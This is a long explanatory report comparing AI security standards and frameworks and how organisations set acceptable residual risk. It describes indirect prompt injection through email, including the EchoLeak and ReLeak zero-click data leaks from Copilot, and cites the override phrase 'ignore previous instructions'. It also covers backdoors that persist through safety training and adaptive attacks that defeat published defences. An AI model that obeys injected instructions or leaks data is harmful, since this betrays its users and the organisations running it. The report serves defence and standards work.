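# AI security standards and how organisations choose security trade-offs for machine learning systems

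## What securing a machine learning system involves

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from rules a programmer wrote and partly from a model, a large set of numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Securing such a system means protecting it from people who want to make it fail, leak information or serve their own purposes. This involves both ordinary computer security and AI-specific security, which deals with attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. Organisations that build or use these systems must decide how much of each they need, and for years they did so without any standard that dealt with attacks on the model itself. Several such standards now exist, but they leave much of that decision to the organisation.

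A company might use an assistant that reads its incoming mail. When an employee asks for everything the company knows about a supplier, the assistant searches the mailbox and shared files, passes what it finds to a large language model (a model that generates text), and returns a summary. Much of what could go wrong here could go wrong with any mail software. A thief could guess an employee's password, the server could run a library with a known vulnerability, or an administrator could give the assistant access to the payroll folder by mistake. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists risks to the security of the underlying software and hardware, and to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, among those that AI systems share with other software. These risks also have established remedies,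 such as access rights, updates and backups.

The new risk is that an outsider can give the assistant instructions by emailing the company. The assistant will eventually pass that email to the model together with an employee's question, and the model may follow a sentence in the email as if the employee had written it. In 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed that this works on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the attack, describes how their email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a second mechanism that removes links. Copilot then leaked company data through an image address on a Microsoft domain that the security settings allowed, without the employee having to click on anything.

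Microsoft repaired the fault and reported no known use of it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each step of such an attack can look innocent on its own: an email arrives, the assistant retrieves documents it has permission to read, and it contacts a web address. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026) described three more attacks of the same kind on the same product in *ReLeak*. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in the subject, but the flaws were real enough for Microsoft to fix. It fixed the last of them on 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and again there were no known victims.

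### Five kinds of attack

The mail assistant's problem is one of several. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive models, which classify or forecast, and generative models, which produce text or images. Five classes of attack matter most for what follows.

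**Evasion** alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In one well-known experiment, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs and an image classifier misread them. Researchers often compute the smallest change that will fool the model, but criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had doctored, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring an image.

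**Poisoning** corrupts the training data, or the model itself, before anyone uses it. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift what its spam filter had learned so that later malicious mail would get through. They could try this because the filter kept learning from the mail it received. A subtler version plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture.

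In **model extraction**, an attacker uses queries to learn about a model that its owner keeps secret. Suppose a company charges for access to a model that scores loan applications. A rival sends it many applications, records the scores, and trains a substitute on them. The substitute won't be an exact copy, but it may perform about as well. An attacker who holds a close copy can also practise evasion on it in private before attacking the original.

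A **membership inference** attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Models usually have lower error on their training examples than on other examples, and the simplest attack relies on this difference. The attacker computes the model's error $L(x)$ on a record $x$ and guesses that the record was in the training set if $L(x) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the average error on training examples. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

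**Prompt injection** puts instructions into text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its intended use. The user can type the instructions in directly, or a third party can plant them in a document, web page or email. The second form, called indirect, threatens the mail assistant, and its victim is often the user. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets a model built into a mail program to forward messages to the attacker's inbox. An injected email could also make the model send copies of that email to everyone in the contact list, as a computer worm does.

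Few systems face all five to the same degree. If the developer of the mail assistant never trains its model on the company's mail, membership inference reveals nothing about that mail, but indirect injection remains a threat. Security specialists therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. An attacker who can only send queries and read the answers is in a weaker position than one who has the model's internal numbers. An adaptive attacker, who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it, is the hardest to stop.

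### Why a model cannot be patched like a program

A security hole in a conventional program usually comes from a faulty piece of code, and correcting that code closes the hole. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this expectation fails with language models. SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, works on websites that paste a visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command into the form can get the database to run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never executes the text, whatever it contains.

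A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Its input is one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from everything that came before, whether that was the employer's instruction or a stranger's email. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Blocking the phrase "ignore previous instructions" achieves little, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. Developers can make an attack harder by marking outside text as data or training the model to give it less weight, but they may never make it impossible.

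The other attack classes are also hard to defend against. A model's flaws lie in its weights, the numbers that training produced, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit weights as they can often audit open-source code. Retraining may not remove the flaws, since researchers have built backdoors that survive both later fine-tuning and extra safety training. Widely used machine learning algorithms also lack the mathematical guarantees that parts of modern cryptography offer under stated conditions, and developers adopt most defences because they seem to work. One theoretical result shows that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer does not eliminate the risk.

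Microsoft repaired Copilot four times. But a developer can close one route by which data leaves without stopping the model from confusing data with instructions. Three new routes appeared a year after the first, as one would expect if this had happened. This is why David C has more confidence in limits on what the system around the model can do. One rule, which came out of an exchange between two software developers, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The mail assistant would then lose access to sensitive tools whenever it read mail from outside. This would make it less useful, and nearly every defence involves a similar loss.

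ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, requires developers to supply security patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot. It also advises them to treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. In ETSI's terms, a developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys or maintains it. One organisation can be both. The company with the mail assistant is probably only an operator, so it depends on someone else for any change to the model and mainly controls what the assistant may access.

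### Laws, standards, frameworks and certificates

The documents that set out how organisations should secure machine learning systems differ considerably in how binding they are. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise those who break it. A standard is a document agreed by a recognised standards body, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

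Some standards contain requirements, marked by the word "shall", while others contain only guidance. Under EN 304 223, system operators "shall" test a system before they deploy it and "should" use independent security testers. An operator that tests only with its own staff can therefore still claim to meet the standard, but not if it skips the tests. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, offers guidance on threats to AI systems and sets no requirements.

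A voluntary framework also gives advice, but an agency, company or association issues it without the formal agreement of a standards body. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known example. The NIST taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance too, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement or legal defence.

A European standard counts as harmonised only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. An organisation that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Certification is a process in which an outside body examines a product or an organisation and attests that it meets the requirements of a named standard. It works best where there are requirements to check, and ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess a system against EN 304 223. If the mail assistant were certified in this way, its buyers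 would know that someone had checked the testing, the logging and the access rights, but they would not know whether it could resist the next clever malicious email.

### Risk, and how much of it to accept

No defence is complete, so some risk always remains, and the terms for describing it come from general risk management. NIST defines risk as a measure that combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If the mail assistant misfiles an invoice once a month, costing €500 each time, and has a 1-in-500 chance each year of leaking the plans for a merger, which would cost €3 million, each risk has an expected cost of €6,000 a year. Few directors would feel the same about both, though, and a small company that the leak would bankrupt has good reason to treat them differently.

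The likelihood of an attack and the loss it would cause are both hard to estimate in practice. Microsoft rated the first Copilot flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the same scoring system. Neither score measures how likely an attacker is to try the flaw on a particular company or how much that company would lose.

**Risk appetite** is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is generally willing to seek or keep. The company might accept a fair number of clerical errors in exchange for speed, but very little danger to client secrets. **Risk tolerance** is its readiness to bear a particular risk to reach its objectives, often expressed as a limit, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 a year of a leak that costs over a million euros. **Residual risk** is what remains after the organisation has applied its controls, the technical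 and organisational measures that reduce a risk. In the merger example, the 1-in-500 chance might be the residual risk after filters and restricted access. It exceeds the limit, so the company would have to add controls, give the assistant less to read, raise the limit or drop the project. David C advises that a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable may be a poor use for a language model.

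Official documents use these terms more loosely. ETSI asks operators to choose controls that fit their "corporate risk tolerance" and, a few lines later, to monitor their systems according to "risk appetite", but it defines neither. NIST defines tolerance but leaves out appetite. Either term may refer to a general attitude or to a limit that someone could exceed, so it helps to check which is meant.

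The larger gap concerns who should decide how much residual risk is acceptable, and by what method. NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance because, it says, tolerance depends heavily on context. Vassilev and colleagues also decline, and they deliberately set aside the question of how organisations should make decisions given the attacks and weak defences they catalogue. The company with the mail assistant can therefore learn from these documents what might happen to it and how it might respond, but not when it has done enough. Its directors, security staff or insurer could decide that, as could the developer or a regulator. The clients whose letters are in the mailbox would bear part of the harm from any leak, and perhaps nobody has consulted them.

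## What the published AI security standards require

As of December 2026, there are two finished standards on AI-specific security, EN 304 223, which contains requirements, and ISO/IEC 27090, which contains guidance. European committees are working on a third, prEN 18282, to support the AI Act, and NIST has published early drafts of two sets of guidelines. All of them cover attacks on the model itself, so the earlier gap in coverage has largely closed. But neither finished standard sets a level of protection that a system must reach.

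### The European baseline, EN 304 223

EN 304 223 is based on the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI, one of three standards bodies that the EU recognises, issued its own version in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. One definition in ETSI's text still refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" placed on developers and operators.

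The change of status gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Organisations across Europe can therefore work from one document, which ETSI offers as a free download.

The ETSI standard covers AI systems intended for deployment and is not designed for academics who build systems only for research. Its 13 principles are grouped into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most principles name the parties they mainly apply to, which are developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control permissions to use a system's data and keep that data intact). The principles contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 include at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

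Before the company commits to the mail assistant, it has to write down the business problem it wants to solve, the security risks the assistant would bring and how it would reduce them. It also has to investigate its supplier and give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Mistakenly giving it access to the payroll folder would breach that last requirement.

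The company must then analyse the threats to its system. ETSI recommends that the analysis cover attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. Prompt injection, the mail assistant's main problem, appears in the introduction to the standard but in none of the 72 provisions. The company must still consider it, because the duty covers threats in general and the list only gives examples, but it will need another source to explain how the attack works.

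Developers do much of the work in the second phase. A developer that sells access to its model through an interface has to guard against attacks through that interface, for example by limiting how many queries a customer can send, which slows down anyone trying to copy the model. A developer that trains on public data has to record where the data came from, because it will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends that the record include the address of each page and the time of collection. If someone later reports that an attacker tampered with a website, the developer can check whether and when it collected data from that site.

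In this phase, operators must also keep an inventory of their assets, adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems, and publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability. They must re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, rather than rely only on the developer's test results.

Once the assistant is running, the company has to explain to its employees how their data is used and stored, what the assistant's limitations are and how it might fail. If the developer knows of a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the company, and the company must tell the employees. This provision suits prompt injection well, because employees would at least know that a stranger's email can influence the summary they are reading.

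The clients whose letters are in the mailbox get much less. They seem to belong to ETSI's category of "affected entities", which covers people and technologies that do not necessarily interact with a system. Only one provision mentions this group, and it recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a security incident.

ETSI's use of "should" instead of "shall" also weakens its maintenance requirements. Operators must log system and user actions, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of an attack. A company could leave its logs unread until something went wrong without breaching either provision. However, whoever decommissions the system is required to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

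Most of the "shall" provisions require an action or a document. An assessor can check fairly easily whether a company has trained its staff, written a recovery plan or tested its system before deployment. Provision 5.1.2-2 is harder to check. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", along with unexpected inputs and system failure. No current language model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, since developers cannot rule out prompt injection. The requirement must mean something weaker, but the provision does not specify which attackers a system has to withstand or how often it may fail.

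The companion specification, TS 104 216, could help an assessor, but EN 304 223 lists it among documents that are not necessary for conformance. An organisation can therefore claim to meet the standard without using the companion, so a buyer should ask how the organisation checked its claim.

### Cost and risk tolerance in EN 304 223

Two provisions under the third principle, which covers evaluating threats and managing risks, largely determine how much protection an operator must put in place. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires system operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, based on "a range of considerations". The only consideration it names is "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance".

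The operator therefore has a duty to act, but it also sets the risk limit by which its actions would be judged. Suppose two companies run the same mail assistant and write identical threat analyses. One cuts off the assistant's web access and makes an employee approve every message it sends. The other only installs a filter, because its directors accept more risk and do not want to slow the staff down. Both can claim to have met the provision. ETSI does not require either company to write down its risk tolerance, nor does it specify who in the company must approve it.

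The wording also leaves it unclear whether an operator may do nothing about a risk. A strict assessor could argue that every identified risk needs at least one control and that tolerance only affects which control is chosen. On a looser reading, a risk already within the company's tolerance needs no further treatment. The looser reading fits ordinary risk management, where accepting a risk is a normal option, and I expect most operators to adopt it.

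ETSI sets stricter requirements for the components an operator uses than for the risk it accepts. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with its users. The justification might be, for example, that no other supplier existed. ETSI has no similar requirement for an operator that chooses a cheap control over a better one because its risk tolerance allows it.

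Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends that developers and operators monitor their infrastructure "according to risk appetite", and warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after they have applied controls. This presumably means higher than in traditional software, since the introduction contrasts AI with it, but the provision does not specify the comparison.

This warning is a problem for any company that holds all its software to a single limit. The mail assistant, for example, was still over the company's limit after filters and restricted access, as anyone who had read provision 5.1.3-4 would have expected. But the provision gives no guidance on whether to set a higher limit for AI or give up the project, and nobody has to sign for the remaining risk.

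### Guidance on threats in ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 27090 covers the attacks in more detail. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute. Its official scope covers organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI systems. It aims to inform them about the consequences of AI-specific threats and how to detect and mitigate those threats.

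The committee began work in 2022, according to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on an independent website about information security standards. The resulting document covers at least a dozen threats, including all five classes of attack from the previous section. It spends about a page on each, describing the threat, its possible consequences for an organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets they endanger, so a company can look up, for example, what threatens its training data.

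One of the main clauses covers mitigations and how they interact with threats and with each other. This is useful because companies usually apply several controls at once, and a checklist that treats each one separately can miss conflicts between them. For example, logging every question and answer would help the company with the mail assistant trace an injected instruction, but the log would contain much of the confidential mail the company was trying to protect.

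IsecT also points out that the standard is mainly about deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaves aside accidents, design flaws and insiders. It adds that the standard addresses threats that concern the owner of an AI system, not the ways in which AI might threaten users or third parties. A company that relied on the standard alone could analyse its own losses thoroughly and still overlook part of what a leak would do to its clients.

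ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company cannot fail to comply with it, and a certificate of compliance would mean little. It works better as a companion to ETSI's EN 304 223, which requires a threat analysis but describes few threats. ISO/IEC 27090 describes the threats, including prompt injection. A company using both documents must still decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

### The draft for high-risk systems, prEN 18282

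The draft European standard prEN 18282 is the most closely tied to law. CEN and CENELEC, the other two EU-recognised European standards bodies, are writing it at the European Commission's request. It supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which concerns the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as tools that sift job applications. Its requirements apply mainly to the provider, which is whoever develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The draft would probably not cover the company with the mail assistant, though it allows voluntary use with other systems.

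Nobody can claim to meet the standard yet because it is still a draft. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), carries a warning that it is subject to change and may not be referred to as a European Standard. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*. This stage, called the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026). In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body.

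In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, still listed the draft as under development. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry gives a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the draft as not harmonised. That date could slip, as the earlier one did.

The first edition of prEN 18282 may be published without the usual formal vote. In an update on their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that a draft can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version. A weakness that a commenter found in the summer of 2026 could then remain in the published standard until it is revised. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and justify it by the urgent demand for standards to support the AI Act.

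The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. It was approved in June 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, which makes it harmonised. The standard touches on cybersecurity, but it mainly covers how a provider organises its work and does not replace a standard on attacks.

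Outsiders can read only part of prEN 18282 without paying. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, and stops on page 13 of a document that runs to at least 55. It shows only the headings of Clauses 5 to 12, which hold the substance. DIN sells the full draft from €149.80. Access to the process has also drawn criticism, and in November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make work on AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

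The headings show how the draft fits together. A provider determines the circumstances in which its system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and relevant risks, in that order. It then selects measures against the risks, tests the system and documents each step.

The provider of a tool that screens job applications might start by noting that anyone can send in a CV and that the tool learns from past hiring decisions. One vulnerability is that the language model can treat data as instructions, and the matching threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The provider would then judge how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do, including to honest applicants who lose their place. If the risk is relevant, the provider might strip hidden text from documents before the model processes them, then test whether applicants could still get an instruction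 through.

The draft sorts the measures by type of attack: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and the exploitation of model flaws. For each type, it includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" here means limiting or containing the consequences. Against data poisoning, the provider of the hiring tool could check where its training examples come from, watch for sudden shifts in scores, stop retraining when it sees one, restore an earlier model, and limit how far any batch of new data can change the results.

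Threats to generative models have a separate subclause of about a page, judging by the table of contents, while the other five types of attack share roughly eleven pages. This seems thin for systems built on large language models, although the definitions cover both direct and indirect prompt injection, and some of the general measures will also apply to these systems.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If the final standard does this, it will go further than EN 304 223. The relevant subclauses are 9.3, on risk acceptance and its link to risk control measures, and 11.9, on acceptance criteria for tests. Judging by the page numbers, each is less than a page long, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for different attacks and kinds of system. The provider may well have to set and defend its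 own criteria, but checking this requires the paid text.

CEN and CENELEC likewise state in the draft's introduction, which is free to read, that no one can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the aim is an "appropriate" level of resilience given the system's purpose, context and foreseeable misuse. The draft's results feed into the provider's overall risk management, and the draft does not set up a separate risk management system. Another unfinished standard, prEN 18228, covers the provider's overall risk management.

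A further principle lets the provider use a different measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it can justify that measure in the technical documentation. This is sensible because some defences work only for certain models and others are still largely experimental. But the provider is the first to judge what is reasonably attainable, and one that is short of money will be tempted to call a technique unattainable too readily. It still has to document its reasons, which others can then challenge, whereas an operator that relies on its risk tolerance under EN 304 223 has no such duty.

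The draft's definitions leave some doubt about whose losses count. Its general definition of risk, taken from the AI Act, is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its definition of cybersecurity risk covers loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to that definition refers to harm to "an organization". An analysis based on the second definition could therefore leave out harm to a rejected applicant, which the first definition includes. The introduction does mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider that counted only its own losses would read the draft too narrowly.

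### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST's two projects are voluntary guidelines for most organisations, and both are unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the more general of the two and appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, to AI. The draft assumes that an organisation already has such a programme.

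It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns AI-specific security in the sense used here. Six tables, one for each function of the framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), list proposed priorities and considerations for each area. The same outcome can therefore have a different priority for a company that runs an AI system than for one that mainly worries about AI-written phishing emails.

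This ranking helps a company decide where to start, but not how much to do. Megas and colleagues write that each organisation will have to decide how to assess and manage the effects of adopting AI. They also asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect the priorities, so the ranking may change.

Comments on the draft profile closed on 30 January 2026. NIST reported that participants at a workshop that month raised the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent terms and ideas for more specific risk-based guidance. Three online working sessions followed in April and May. The current project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no newer draft. The change from "AI" to "SI" in the name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial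 Intelligence".

The second project is closer to day-to-day security work. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for computer systems in general, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can change a control, add guidance for a particular application or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, the catalogue might require vulnerability scans but let the organisation decide how often to run them.

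The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when it became COSIS under the same executive order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of developers. An agent here is a system that uses tools to act, for example to send mail or change records. The mail assistant falls under the first use case while it only writes summaries, and would probably fall under the third as well if it sent replies by itself.

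Neither of those overlays has appeared. The project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive systems from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). The page was updated in October and lists neither draft. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It also began separate work on standards for agents in 2026, but a company that needs controls for an agent now has no finished NIST overlay to use.

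The outline does show how the method works. NIST starts with the attacks in its own taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, and matches them to controls in the catalogue. It removes the controls it assumes an organisation already has and adapts the rest to two example systems, one that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. In the sample control on least privilege, NIST adds that an organisation should give services, models and data pipelines, as well as people, only the access they need.

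Least privilege is still included, even though an organisation should already have it, because applying it to a model needs some explanation.

The outline's summary table lists eleven sample controls. For ten of them, NIST proposes to change only the explanatory discussion. For the eleventh, vulnerability scanning, it would also recommend a value for a parameter the catalogue leaves open. The table is a small sample that NIST calls incomplete, but it suggests that the overlays will mostly explain how to apply existing controls to AI.

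NIST comes closer to a graded level of security here than elsewhere. The outline assumes a "moderate impact" system, which in US federal terms is one where a breach would have a serious but not catastrophic effect. It also assumes that the organisation has already applied the controls for that level. The grade depends on the possible consequences of a breach and determines which controls apply, but it does not measure how well a model resists attack. NIST asked reviewers whether another starting point would be better. A small firm without those controls could not begin with the overlay.

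The organisation also makes the final decision. According to the outline, it tailors and applies the controls "on an as-needed basis" and should consider adapting them further to its own system. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a process for managing cybersecurity risk. The organisation has to use that process, which the overlay does not supply, to determine what risk is acceptable.

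### Industry catalogues

Security staff who cannot wait for the official drafts often use catalogues from industry and non-profit groups. OWASP, a foundation for software security, maintains the AI Exchange, an open collection of threats to AI systems and controls against them. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems and the mitigations that match them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of control objectives that companies can use to assess themselves or their suppliers.

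The company with the mail assistant could use ATLAS to work out how an attacker might proceed, the AI Exchange to find controls against each step, and the matrix to draw up questions for its supplier. Resources like these can also fill gaps in the official texts. For example, the 2025 edition of OWASP's separate top-ten list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first, but no provision of EN 304 223 names it.

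The official standards and the catalogues complement each other. ETSI refers readers to the AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and to ATLAS under five. The catalogues can change faster than a standard that needs the agreement of national bodies. But an organisation that uses the catalogues does not have to adopt any particular control unless a customer's contract requires it, and it still has to set its own limit on risk.

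### Status and binding force compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Document | Status | Binding force | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | European Standard, adopted December 2025 | Voluntary; contains requirements for those who claim to meet it | The system operator, through its own risk tolerance |
| TS 104 216 | ETSI technical specification | Voluntary; not needed to claim conformance with EN 304 223 | Follows EN 304 223 |
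| ISO/IEC 27090 | International standard, published October 2026 | Guidance only | The organisation |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; enquiry opened May 2026 | None as a draft; meant to support a legal duty under the AI Act | Probably the provider, with written reasons; the clauses on acceptance are not free to read |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary guidelines | The organisation |
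| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper and one annotated outline | None yet; planned as guidelines | The organisation, through its existing risk process |
| OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS, CSA AI Controls Matrix | Published catalogues | Voluntary | The organisation, or a customer by contract |

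## Why the standards set no required level of security

Encryption standards can state how strong the protection must be. US federal rules, as summarised in Keylength's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, forbid protecting new data with a key whose strength is only 80 bits. No finished AI security standard sets a comparable requirement, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed against a mail assistant. The main reason is that researchers have no agreed way to measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. Theory also suggests that complete resistance cannot be achieved, and the technology changes faster than committees can write standards.

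### What a key length measures

Encryption scrambles data with a secret string of bits called a key, and an attacker can always try every possible key. A key of $s$ bits has $2^s$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. If an attacker can test $10^{18}$ keys a second, trying all $2^{80}$ keys would take two weeks, while trying all $2^{128}$ would take about 11 trillion years.

Cryptographers measure a method's strength by the amount of work needed to break it. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision, gives a method a strength of $s$ bits if breaking it takes about $2^s$ operations. If attackers know a faster attack than trying every key, the key has to be longer to provide the same strength. RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key to match a 128-bit key for AES, a widely used cipher. A company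 can therefore compare different methods on one scale, and an auditor can check the key length in a settings file.

The scale is uncertain because it is based on the best known attack. NIST acknowledges that advances in codebreaking and the prospect of quantum computers have raised doubts about measuring security with a single number. It now also sorts newer methods into five categories. To qualify for the lowest, a method must take at least as much computing power to break as a key search on AES-128. RSA doesn't qualify, because a quantum computer could break it with fairly little computing power. The estimates also assume that people generate and handle their keys properly, which they often don't.

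A recent announcement shows how an estimate can fail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. According to the statement, people come to trust a cryptographic system after repeated attempts to break it have failed. Most defences for language models have not survived such attempts for long.

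### What a test of a model measures

Researchers usually test a defence against prompt injection by running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. AgentDojo, a common test for agents, has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Suppose the company's mail assistant resists all 629 attacks.

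If future attacks were random draws from the same pool, this result would be quite informative. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which here is about 0.5%. But email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can send a lot of it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others, then 500 attempts have a chance of $1 - 0.995^{500}$, or about 92%, of at least one success.

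Attackers also don't draw at random. They look for whatever works. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds, $A$ the set of all attacks open to the attacker, and $T$ the smaller set that the testers tried. The company needs to know the largest value of $p(a)$ in $A$, but the test can only reveal the largest value in $T$:

$$\max_{a \in T} p(a) \le \max_{a \in A} p(a)$$

Testing can show that a system is weak, but a good result may only mean that the testers didn't think of the attacks that would have worked.

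Nobody has tried every possible attack on AES, so, as with a machine learning system, there may be a stronger attack that nobody has found. But cryptographers can estimate how much computation the best known attack would need, and for a good cipher that amount has stayed enormous despite years of work to reduce it. An attack success rate doesn't measure the effort an attacker would need. A 2% success rate for a list of last year's attacks is much weaker evidence of security than a 2% success rate for an expert given a month.

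The rates also do not allow a fair comparison between defences. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so papers use different assumptions and methods, and their results routinely cannot be compared. Results for one version of a model may not even apply to another version. Many organisations run a quantised model, which stores its weights with less precision to save memory and computing time. Quantisation can reduce a model's resistance to attack, and researchers have built models that look harmless at full precision but become harmful once quantised. A certificate for the original model would therefore be weak evidence that the quantised version is secure.

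### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that fixed tests mislead. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model past its own rules), using attacks adapted to each defence. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

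Defences with very different designs failed. Two that emphasise the user's own request had failure rates as low as 1% on a fixed test and above 95% under adaptive attack. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence, which relied on a secret check, failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know about the check and 95% of the time against those who did.

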